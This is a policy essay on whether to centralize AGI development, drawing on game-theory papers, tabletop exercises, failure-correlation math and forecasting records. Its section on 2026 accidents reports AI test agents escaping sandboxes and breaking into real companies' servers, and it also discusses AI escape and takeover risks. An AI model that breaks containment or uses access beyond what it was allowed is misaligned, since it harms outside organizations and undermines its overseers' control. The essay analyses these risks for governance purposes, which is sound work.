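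Abraham and colleagues also repeat the game until someone builds AGI. Cooperation is then easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because each country has more to lose if cooperation breaks down. It is also easier if cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. Shorter expected timelines weaken both incentives to cooperate.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts from a game in which cooperation gives the highest economic growth but each country's best strategy is to sabotage the other. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, and so does adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a preemptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible only after Root adds shared dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment. The two papers differ on what repetition does, but in both, cooperation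 depends on large shared risks.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, because any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect rivals to disable its project. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, replies that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China has the means to carry it out without nuclear weapons. If sabotage did work, a single project would presumably be easier to target than several companies with separate staff and data centers.

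Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that a country could have a reason to start a preventive war if it feared a rival would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dictate terms to everyone else. They doubt that being first to AGI would bring such an advantage. If it didn't, the loser could catch up, so there would be less reason to race. Sarah Kreps, by contrast, argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable.

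### How people reacted to a rival's moonshot

RAND has run one such crisis as a tabletop exercise. Rich Girven, describing the exercise program for RAND, reports 52 sessions across nine crisis scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders taking part. In each two-hour session, someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the group recommends a course of action to the president.

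*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. US intelligence first tells the participants that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading US company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

Participants first wanted to know whether the Chinese timetable and the American company's claim were true, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. Many recommended investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American companies, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Participants who worried mostly about falling behind China wanted to accelerate American progress or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about safety were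 willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. People who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive action, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures.

These results give limited support to Hadshar and Davidson's fear that one country's centralized effort will make the other speed up. No group faced a version in which many Chinese companies were making the same progress without a state program, so participants may have been reacting to the 12-month deadline more than to the centralization. They also had only two hours and nothing at stake. The exercises do show fairly well how much the response depended on each person's beliefs about AGI, which a real government would have little time to examine.

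### Theft of model weights

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have more money than any single company, and probably the government's best security. But thieves would have a stronger reason to attack it, and might attack earlier, before its defenses were ready. A very large project would also have more employees to bribe and more buildings to enter, so it could be less secure than a few small ones. The government could protect several companies too, by helping them or by legally requiring strong security.

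Readers of the analysis were skeptical about that last possibility, because if several companies have similar models, a thief needs to steal from only the least secure one, and each additional company adds people who might leak. Another reader objected to comparing one project with several on the same date, because the danger depends mostly on how capable the stolen model is. If pooling computing power lets a single project reach a given capability two years sooner, it has two fewer years to prepare its defenses.

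Hadshar and Davidson think centralizing would make model weights harder to steal but increase the motive to steal them, and they can't tell which effect is larger. Which is larger probably depends on the thief. A criminal group might badly want the weights but be unable to get past government security. China has far more resources, and if the United States centralized, China's motive would be stronger than almost anyone else's. Centralization is therefore more likely to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals than to protect the American lead over China.

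### Power concentration

Merging competitors gives the remaining project more resources and removes the outsiders best able to notice if it abuses those resources. Experts at rival companies have the skill to find a hidden loyalty in a model and a commercial reason to expose it. Competition also pushes companies to sell better models to more people for less money. A single project could keep its best system for itself, leaving everyone else further behind. It would probably also be closer to the government. The president's time is limited, so the White House could be involved much more deeply in one project than in each of five.

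A well-designed project could reduce these dangers by letting companies compete to sell its models, limiting what the project may do with its money, and publishing its risk analyses. Hadshar and Davidson consider such rules weaker than competition, because the people running a monopoly can change its rules, while a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive.

Keeping several companies doesn't guarantee that power stays spread out. Training may become so expensive that most companies drop out, or one company's AI may start improving itself and leave the others behind. Hadshar and Davidson reply that high costs reduce the number of companies, but not necessarily to one, since a second company can still enter if the revenue is more than double the cost of training. They suggest that regulators could stop a leader from pulling away by making it sell cheap access to models nearly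 as good as its best. Regulators might also make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. Competition can also make it easier to install hidden loyalties in an AI, because a chief executive can use the race as an excuse to skip the checks that would find them.

Hadshar and Davidson guess that centralizing would be worse than having several projects, mainly because they think a single project would greatly increase power concentration. They think regulation could deal with most of the racing between American companies, and that the government could secure several companies well enough. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at under 10%, lower than many other researchers do. One reader objected that the whole conclusion depends on this number. A small group can abuse a powerful AI only if the AI obeys it, so someone who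 expects AI systems to escape human control has much less reason to worry about who owns them. Hadshar and Davidson list this trade-off among the ways they could be wrong, and say they haven't modeled it.

They are more confident that the quality of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A single project could be confined to the first stage of training and to safety tests, leaving the rest to private companies. Alternatively, several companies could continue but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Both designs need a competent government, so a country that would run one project badly would probably also regulate several badly. One reader stopped writing a similar article after deciding that the US administration would appoint somebody who didn't take the dangers seriously.

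### More chances to fail and to succeed

Another reader objected that Hadshar and Davidson had left out the risk from repeated attempts to build AGI. Each separate attempt might produce a disastrous AI. If one disaster is enough to ruin everyone, the world should make as few attempts as possible, even if no team is racing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, only the winner's AI counts, and extra teams do harm by making the winner careless.

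Suppose five projects each have a 10% chance of failing, and their failures are independent. Then

chance that at least one fails = 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

chance that all five fail = 0.1⁵ = 0.001%

The 41% matters if one failure ruins everyone, as it would if an escaped AI spread and nobody could stop it. The 0.001% matters if one success protects everyone, as it would if a safe AI could defend against all the others. A single project with a 20% chance of failing would therefore carry about half the risk of the five if one failure is fatal, but 20,000 times their risk if one success is enough. So the argument over how many projects there should be is partly about whether attack or defense will be easier.

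Both figures change if the projects can fail for the same reason. If their failures are fully correlated, so that all five fail or none does, both figures are 10% and the extra projects make no difference. Partial correlation is more realistic. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a common flaw that would make all five fail, and each project also has enough risk of its own to bring its total chance of failure to 10%.

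| How failures are related | At least one of five fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.001% |
| Half of each project's risk comes from a common flaw | 28% | 5% |
| Fully correlated | 10% | 10% |

The shared flaw reduces the chance of at least one failure by about a third, but makes it 5,000 times more likely that all five projects fail. Anyone who supports many projects because they back each other up therefore has to show that the projects really differ. If they use similar training methods and the same outside testers, five projects may provide little more safety than one, and each could still have a separate accident.

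### Who has to be wrong

Some dangers come from a decision rather than an accident, such as publishing the weights of a model that terrorists could use. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies cases where any member of a group can act alone and all of them mean well. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one to introduce them. The landowner Thomas Austin did so, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm.

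In their model, each of N people estimates the value of an action and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain independent random errors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the action's true value is −1, so nobody should take it. Each person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile, and the chance that somebody acts is

1 − (1 − 0.16)^N

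The chance that at least one person wrongly acts is about 50% for four people and 58% for five, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. Better intentions don't help, because everyone already means well. Members can protect the group by being more cautious when it is larger. Bostrom and colleagues find that if actions are equally likely to be good or bad, and their typical value is about as large as the typical error in estimating it, two people should each act only on estimates above 0.54, and four people only on estimates above 1.

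The same mathematics applies in reverse when any one participant can stop a project. Forethought's plan for an international project would give nine founding countries access to kill switches. If continuing the project had a true value of +1 and each country judged independently with the same errors, there would be a 79% chance that at least one would wrongly shut it down. That risk might be acceptable for a pause that the other countries could end after a discussion, but letting any one country destroy the chips would be a poor rule.

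*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to conform. A rule that restrains a reckless scientist would also restrain a whistleblower. This objection is weaker for open-weight releases than for most past cases of people acting alone, because nobody can take the weights back if the developer turns out to be wrong.

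In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) consider two kinds of mistake, accepting bad projects and rejecting good ones. In their polyarchy, two firms judge each project separately and either can accept it. In a hierarchy, one bureau passes the projects it likes to a second bureau, which makes the final decision. If a single judge accepts a project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 2p − p². The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

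Suppose judges decide whether to release new AI models. Each judge approves 80% of the safe models and 30% of the dangerous ones, and their errors are independent. In the last row, which isn't part of Sah and Stiglitz's basic comparison, either of two companies can propose a release, but one regulator has to approve it.

| Who decides | Safe models released | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
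| One judge | 80% | 30% |
| Hierarchy: two judges, both must approve | 64% | 9% |
| Polyarchy: two judges, either can approve | 96% | 51% |
| Two companies and one regulator | 77% | 15% |

If a dangerous model does as much harm as a safe one does good, and half of all models are safe, the hierarchy does slightly better than the polyarchy. If a dangerous model does ten times as much harm, the polyarchy is better only when more than 93% of models are safe. High stakes therefore favor a second check. The arrangement with two companies and a regulator has one and rejects fewer safe models than the hierarchy, although the comparison is a little unfair because this arrangement uses three judges.

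A single project is a hierarchy in this sense only if a second judge can refuse what the director approves. If nobody can, the project belongs in the first row and would release more than three times as many dangerous models as a hierarchy. The expert board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would be a second judge only if its members formed their own opinion instead of relying on what the director told them.

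### Accidents and discoveries in 2026

Several developers had similar accidents in 2026, which gives some evidence on how independent their failures are. In July, an OpenAI test agent broke out of its test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, calls this "more of a containment story than an attacker story". Anthropic then searched its own records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems. In each, the tester had asked Claude to find a hidden piece of information on another computer and told it that the environment was a simulation. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and in September Google confirmed that Gemini models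 had entered three companies' servers in May.

The same outside testing company, Irregular, was involved in Anthropic's three incidents and in Google's. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes Anthropic's incidents to a misconfiguration in a third-party test environment, and *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) reports a misconfiguration by the testing partner in Google's case. Two competing developers therefore shared an external weak point. The models also contributed. Anthropic judged that Claude had discounted evidence that its surroundings were real and had pursued its task recklessly. When models from different companies behave so similarly in the same situation, their failures are hard to treat as independent, although a handful of incidents can't show how strongly they are correlated.

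Having several developers still helped, since Anthropic looked for these incidents only after OpenAI disclosed one. But this kind of checking depends on disclosure. Google's incident was the earliest with a known date, and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Google kept quiet about it for months. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google confirmed the details after *The Wall Street Journal* published them. An earlier disclosure might have led the other developers to check their own tests in the spring.

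Outsiders can also check a developer without competing with it. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees who may share confidential information. This is far more access than METR had for its earlier report on several companies. A national project could allow the same access, but it could more easily refuse by classifying the records.

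On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both told the US government first, and both are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. Neither company could have contained the discovery by keeping its own work secret, because the other had made it too. A single project would have left only one source in the United States, but it would have had no effect on developers abroad.

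Supporters of competition can cite the responsible behavior of both companies, but it is weak evidence of what would happen with 20 developers. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, two developers deciding independently would both hold back from an action with a true value of −1 about 71% of the time. The two companies also consulted the government before speaking publicly, which is the kind of shared decision that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. A developer that had found the same weaknesses and wanted to exploit them would have had good reason to stay silent.

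## Building scenarios and a table of outcomes

Decision makers can compare the policies and their dangers in a table. Each row is a policy, each column is a scenario (one consistent description of how the world could turn out), and each cell gives the policy's result in that scenario. Such a table is easy to draw for roulette, where the rows are the possible bets and the columns are the slots where the ball can land, but in AI policy someone has to come up with both the policies and the scenarios.

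Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, calls building the scenarios and table "structuring" and separates it from choosing, which starts once the table exists. Philosophers and economists have proposed many rules for choosing under deep uncertainty, but the rules assume that someone has already drawn up the table. Analysts who advise on reservoirs and airports put much more of their effort into structuring. Helgeson suggests that structuring accounts for more of the difficulty as uncertainty deepens. In the AI debate, for example, if supporters of a national project list only scenarios about racing, the table will probably favor their project whichever rule is applied.

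The work has six steps, though people often have to go back and repeat some of them:

1. Decide what counts as success, before comparing any policies.
2. Pick the uncertainties that would change the choice. A question can stay out if its answer would help or hurt every policy equally.
3. Combine the possible answers into candidate scenarios.
4. Discard combinations that contradict themselves, and keep a few that differ widely.
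5. Score every policy in every scenario, and write down the reason for each score.
6. Have people who disagree about the policies check each other's scores.

### From hundreds of futures to a handful

Steps 3 and 4 are the most mechanical. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how the office built its first set of scenarios in 2023. It chose five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and wrote two extreme outcomes for each, giving 32 combinations. Staff compared the outcomes and threw out combinations that made no sense, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The new edition adds a sixth uncertainty, the effect of AI on jobs. The office doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is, and it leaves out anything the UK government might do so that departments can test their own policies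 against the scenarios.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The centre discarded the inconsistent, implausible and irrelevant combinations and grouped the rest into about ten types. It then revised its drafts with comments from 20 outside experts, none of whom worked directly for the AI industry.

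*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralized or decentralized. RAND has published eight AGI scenarios about how centralized or decentralized development could help or harm the United States. A European government can treat the number of American projects as an uncertainty because it has little influence over that number. The US government is the one deciding how many projects there should be, so its table should list the number of projects in the rows, as options.

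Planners can also start from a policy and look for the conditions that would make it fail. Helgeson's example is Boston's water supply. The planners want at least a 95% chance of meeting all demand in any given year, and they work out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would make the existing reservoirs miss that target. This gives two scenarios, "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough", and climate scientists then need to assess only those two. With a good computer model, analysts can search many more factors in the same way. For AI, planners would look for the conditions under which a national project would turn out badly, and use those conditions to define a scenario.

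A drawback of simple scenarios is that each one lumps together very different outcomes. A reservoir system that works 90% of the time and one that works 30% of the time both count as "Too Dry". Similarly, a scenario called "abuse of power" could include both a president who spies on opponents and a dictatorship that never ends.

### Eight worlds

The fullest public example for American AI policy is *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Jake Sullivan, the US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who used to build AI systems for the government. Sullivan and Feldman first define success as AI strengthening national security, widely shared prosperity, and democratic values at home and among allies. Then they ask three questions. Will AI progress accelerate toward superintelligence, or will it level off for a long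 time, with AI still very good at some things and poor at others? Will breakthroughs be easy for others to copy? Is China racing to build the best AI, or mainly trying to spread and imitate what already exists? Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

| World | Progress | Catching up | China | What Sullivan and Feldman suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a Manhattan Project 2.0, with very strict security and export controls |
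| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead and use some of it for safety |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and prepare the country for attacks |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defenses, or hold back |
| Five | Levels off | Hard | Racing | Fund research and industry for a long contest |
| Six | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety and public benefit |
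| Seven | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad, perhaps by releasing safe versions openly |
| Eight | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Compete on deployment, since open models will probably dominate |

A Manhattan-style effort fits World One best. Whoever reaches superintelligence first could gain a lasting advantage, rivals can't easily copy it, and China is trying to build it. Spending huge amounts of public money and working in secret might then make sense. World Three differs only in that catching up is easy. A single national champion would have "little security value" there, because others would soon have whatever it built. The money would do more good protecting computer networks and preparing for biological attacks. So anyone who wants a national project for the sake of American security has to believe that its work would be hard to copy.

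Even in World One, Sullivan and Feldman leave it to policymakers to decide whether there should be one project. A Manhattan Project 2.0 could put development in a single organization for tighter security, or it could keep several laboratories in competition because parallel experiments might get results faster.

The question about catching up is also hard to answer because the importance of a lag depends on how fast AI is progressing. A lag of seven months, Epoch AI's average for Chinese models, could be decisive if AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, but would hardly matter if progress had leveled off. The same gap might therefore count as "hard to catch up" in World One and "easy" in World Seven, so the three questions are less separate than they appear in the table. Sullivan and Feldman accept that each answer is a matter of degree.

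They advise policymakers to take whichever of the eight worlds seems most likely as a base case and ask whether each proposed policy makes sense there. Policymakers should then look for ways to avoid or soften the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, even if those worlds are unlikely. Finally, they should hedge by finding out which policies work in several worlds, which could be reversed, and which would do damage if the base case were wrong.

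Starting from a base case is risky under deep uncertainty. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns of anchoring, in which a first estimate distorts all later ones, and says it is more likely when planners rely on a single scenario. Sullivan and Feldman partly guard against this by testing policies in the other seven worlds, but the base case could still influence which policies people propose. Helgeson describes this problem in climate planning, where people who begin with a forecast design options for the most likely futures and end up with too few if the forecast was overconfident. A group that can't agree on the most likely world could skip the base case and go straight to hedging.

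### Fewer futures in more detail

Sullivan and Feldman give each world a few paragraphs. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers a narrower range. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines the choices facing the United States and China in four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. The world could pass through these phases in turn, so they are useful for testing whether a policy that works today would still work after a breakthrough, but not how it would do if AGI never came. CNAS also lists five ways AGI could change the balance of power, which make a handy checklist for scoring: economic growth, influence over information, military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and the political effects that follow.

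The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explores a single future in much more detail. It proposes testing any policy by writing a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether each person and government in the story is acting in its own best interests. If the plan is to beat China to AGI, for example, the writer has to describe what the United States does during the year before China catches up. Someone who proposes making AI companies pay for the harm they cause may find that the law is never applied in a story about a close race and an AI that escapes control.

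The AI Futures Project found a flaw in its own plan by writing it out as a scenario. In the draft, the United States and China agreed to a pause, but much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet, so the group added a crash program earlier in the story to develop it. A reader objected that real governments often act on ego or whim instead of interest. The group allows for that, as long as the story gives a reason.

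The group admits that this test is a low bar. A policy needs to pass it to be considered, but passing isn't enough reason to adopt the policy. A long, vivid story can also make its writers overconfident, because people tend to think an event is more likely once they have imagined it in detail. Scenario scrutiny is better than the eight worlds for finding out how a policy might fail, but worse for finding out where.

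### The worked example

The example compares three policies that the US government could adopt: a Single project, Open competition among many lightly regulated developers, and a Licensed group of a few companies under common rules. All the numbers are invented to show how the methods work, so they are not evidence for any of the policies.

A score of 0 means a catastrophe that people can't recover from, and 100 means that AI brings widely shared benefits with no lasting loss of safety or freedom. Equal gaps are supposed to mean equal differences in value, so that going from 10 to 20 is worth as much as going from 80 to 90. Averaging or subtracting scores makes sense only under that assumption.

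| Policy | Racing causes accidents | Abuse of power is the main danger | A rival state mobilizes in reply | Progress slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single project | 70 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Open competition | 15 | 65 | 50 | 90 |
| Licensed group | 40 | 35 | 45 | 60 |

In the first scenario, developers cut back on testing to stay ahead and cause a serious accident. The Single project gets 70 because it has no American competitor, so it can test for longer. Open competition gets 15 because many developers have a reason to skip tests, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. The Licensed group gets 40 because the rules require some testing, but the companies still race to finish it.

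In the second scenario, whoever controls the best AI tries to use it against everyone else. The Single project gets 10 because anyone who takes it over gets everything, and no competitor is left to notice. Open competition gets 65 because others have similar systems and good reason to expose an abuse, although small groups can do more harm. The Licensed group gets 35 because the companies can watch each other, but a government that can revoke their licenses could pressure all of them at once.

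In the third scenario, a rival state starts its own national effort. The Single project gets 30 because it alarms the rival most and offers one obvious target, though a government that controls its whole program can bargain over it. Open competition gets 50 because there is no central program to match or sabotage, but the rival can easily copy what the developers publish. The Licensed group gets 45 because it is less alarming than a national project and better protected than an open market, but it can't coordinate a single response.

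In the fourth scenario, AI improves only gradually, and defenses against misuse keep up. The Single project gets 50 because the country has a slow and expensive monopoly and little danger to justify it. Open competition gets 90 because many developers try many things and most mistakes are small enough to fix. The Licensed group gets 60 because the rules keep out newcomers who would have done no harm.

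Scenario scrutiny can test individual cells in the table, such as the Single project's 70. In one scenario, Congress merges the leading American companies in 2028, and a failed safety test can then hold up a model for months. But a Chinese developer is catching up, and the president, who set up the project to win, wants to know why it has stopped. The director can resist only if the law gives somebody the power to refuse the president. This could still end well, but the merger alone doesn't ensure it, so 70 seems fairer than 95.

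Opponents should do this checking, because few people scrutinize their own plans. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, suggests that scrutinizing one's own plan may turn up awkward problems, while scrutinizing a rival's is a lot of work for little gain. The group did compare its Plan A, a deal between the United States and China, with the alternatives, but it scored all of them itself. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the plan, gave Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, compared with 50% for a plan to sabotage China's AI program and 25% for a race at nearly full speed. Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than the other two. In the sabotage scenario, the major American laboratories merge into one project under the president.

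That may be right, but another *AI 2040* author said in an online discussion that the alternatives got less detail than Plan A. It is hard to say which way this biases the comparison. Working out a plan in detail exposes its problems but also gives its authors a chance to fix them. Nobody did the same for the other plans, and supporters of a national project might have found fixes for theirs. If the two sides still disagree after checking a score, both numbers can go in the table. For example, someone who trusts an independent board of experts to restrain the Single project might change its score from 10 to 30, and everyone could see whether that affected the choice.

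### How a table can mislead

A missing scenario is hard to spot because the table looks complete without it. The Centre for Future Generations left out the combination of powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for planning and the Centre wanted a manageable number of scenarios. If a government built its table from only the remaining combinations, every release of a powerful model in the table would lead to large-scale misuse.

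The Centre may have removed another possibility by accident. Unless there is a treaty, it rules out worlds in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all the others and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Both conditions hold if the developer in front is Chinese, though they sound contradictory. The Centre also considers an arms race unrealistic unless AI can automate AI research, whereas in Sullivan and Feldman's World Five, China races even though progress levels off. Since careful people disagree about which futures are incoherent, anyone building scenarios should record which ones they discarded and why.

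Sullivan and Feldman want AI to support democracy, but none of the three questions behind their eight worlds covers whether the people running an American project would abuse their power. A table for choosing the number of projects needs a column for that risk, or it would leave out the main objection to a single project.

The worked example also lacks a scenario in which AI escapes human control although nobody is racing, and it assumes that slow progress is fairly safe. In "Open Frontier", one of the Government Office for Science scenarios, progress slows but open models nearly catch up with closed ones, and misuse is widespread because attackers have the advantage. The slow-progress scenario from the Centre for Future Generations ends in either a "bright winter" or "decentralised mayhem". In the second ending, a group strips the safeguards from an open model, and criminals use it for a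 wave of ransomware attacks on shops and city governments. Open competition might score 40 there instead of 90. Anyone who finds such a future plausible would do better to give it its own column, because an average of 65 would be wrong for both endings.

People often score hybrids too generously. A hybrid can combine the faults of centralized and distributed development, if the companies go on racing while a few of them gain control of the regulator. Someone who imagines a Licensed group with the caution of a single project and the checks and balances of a market might score it 65, 60, 50 and 85. It would then be within five points of the best policy in every scenario and would win under almost any rule. The example's scores are meant to describe an ordinary version, with competent but overworked inspectors and companies that do roughly what the law requires. Lifland's estimates similarly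 cover a range of ways each plan might turn out once a government had tried it.

Another problem arises when a policy changes which scenario comes about. Helgeson notes that decision theory normally requires the scenarios (columns) to be independent of the policies (rows), just as a bet on red doesn't affect where the roulette ball lands. But a national AI project could make a rival mobilize. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that American policy partly determines which of their worlds arrives, for example because export controls can make catching up harder.

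Using the same scenario probabilities for every policy can cause a large error. If racing and a rival's mobilization are the only scenarios considered, and mobilization has a 20% chance, the Single project's expected score is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62. If starting the project raises the chance of mobilization to 50%, the expected score falls to 50, even though the scores in the table haven't changed. One remedy is to use different probabilities for different policies. Another is to define the column by something the policy can't change, such as a rival that is ready to match whatever it sees, and to score each policy by how much it would give the rival to match. The game Root uses avoids the problem because the rival chooses its own moves.

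Finally, a single score can hide a dispute about values. Helgeson describes a study of four reservoirs in Vietnam that scored hydropower, water for farms and flood protection for Hanoi separately. The researchers discarded only the plans that some other plan beat on every count, and left the managers to weigh the rest. Lifland also used separate measures, giving Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover but only a 42% chance of leading to a great future.

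We can also split the scores for a rival's mobilization into safety and freedom. Suppose the Single project's 30 is the average of 50 for safety and 10 for freedom, and Open competition's 50 is the average of 30 for safety and 70 for freedom. Someone who gives safety 80% of the weight would score the Single project 42 and Open competition 38, which reverses their order.

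## Whether outcomes can be forecast, and what rough probabilities can decide

The worked example's table has a score in every cell, but calculating an expected value also requires a probability for every column. Many people would leave the probabilities out because they believe nobody can forecast AI. We can partly test that belief, because forecasters have made numerical forecasts of AI progress for years, and the dates for many of those forecasts have passed.

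### The record on AI progress

In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have known answers. The table below shows the probabilities that each group gave to AI outcomes that later occurred, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

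| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One wrong belief about the speed of progress could have produced all four misses, so they are closer to one error than to four. The forecasters did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost about $4 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much better than a typical individual's, but not clearly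 better than extending the trend.

More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of its superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on a hard programming test by 2030. By Todd's count, AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

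AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey answered by more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that even in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of these famous problems in September.

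Other forecasts have held up. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%, but the forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. *AI 2027*, an aggressive scenario published in 2025, has been among the most accurate forecasts, and events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as it described.

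Todd blames two mistakes for the worst misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a small step, when under steady progress it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and the later forecasts were more accurate. Forecasts of AI capabilities are therefore informative at least a year or so ahead, but anyone using them should probably lean toward the faster end.

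### Forecasting what a policy would do

A government choosing between one AI project and many needs forecasts of how much each arrangement would change the danger. Questions about test scores don't address that, and neither do most broader questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel forecast when AGI would arrive and how much AI would affect society by 2040. A government could know both answers and still not know whether to merge the AI companies. Eli Lifland's estimates for Plan A and its alternatives are closer to what it needs because they compare policies, but they are one person's judgments about a plan he helped write.

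Alexander separates three kinds of forecast that are easy to confuse. A plain forecast is about whether something will happen. A conditional forecast is about how likely it is if something else happens first, and a causal forecast is about whether that earlier event would cause it. Policy decisions require causal forecasts, and relying on conditional ones can lead to the wrong policy.

Suppose that relations with a rival state will be either calm or tense. In this invented example, a national project would reduce the chance of disaster by a fifth in both cases, but the government is much more likely to start one when relations are tense.

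| | Calm | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that relations are like this | 70% | 30% |
| Chance that the government starts a national project | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of disaster without the project | 5% | 30% |
| Chance of disaster with the project | 4% | 24% |

Across both cases, the chance of disaster is 18% if the government starts a project and 9% if it doesn't. A forecaster who answered the conditional question correctly would report that disaster is twice as likely with a national project, even though the project lowers the risk. The forecaster can avoid this mistake by considering calm and tense relations separately. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could do this for many background conditions at once. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a team of people but manageable for an AI.

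AI systems are now about as good as the best people at plain forecasts. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. AI systems seem to be worse at conditional forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones, and experts there still put them below top superforecasters.

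Causal forecasts are harder to test because we can observe only what follows from the decision that was made. If the United States merges its AI companies, nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. The institute is trying *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilization, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times. This can show whether a forecaster understands cause and effect in the game, but not whether they understand real actors such as the Chinese government.

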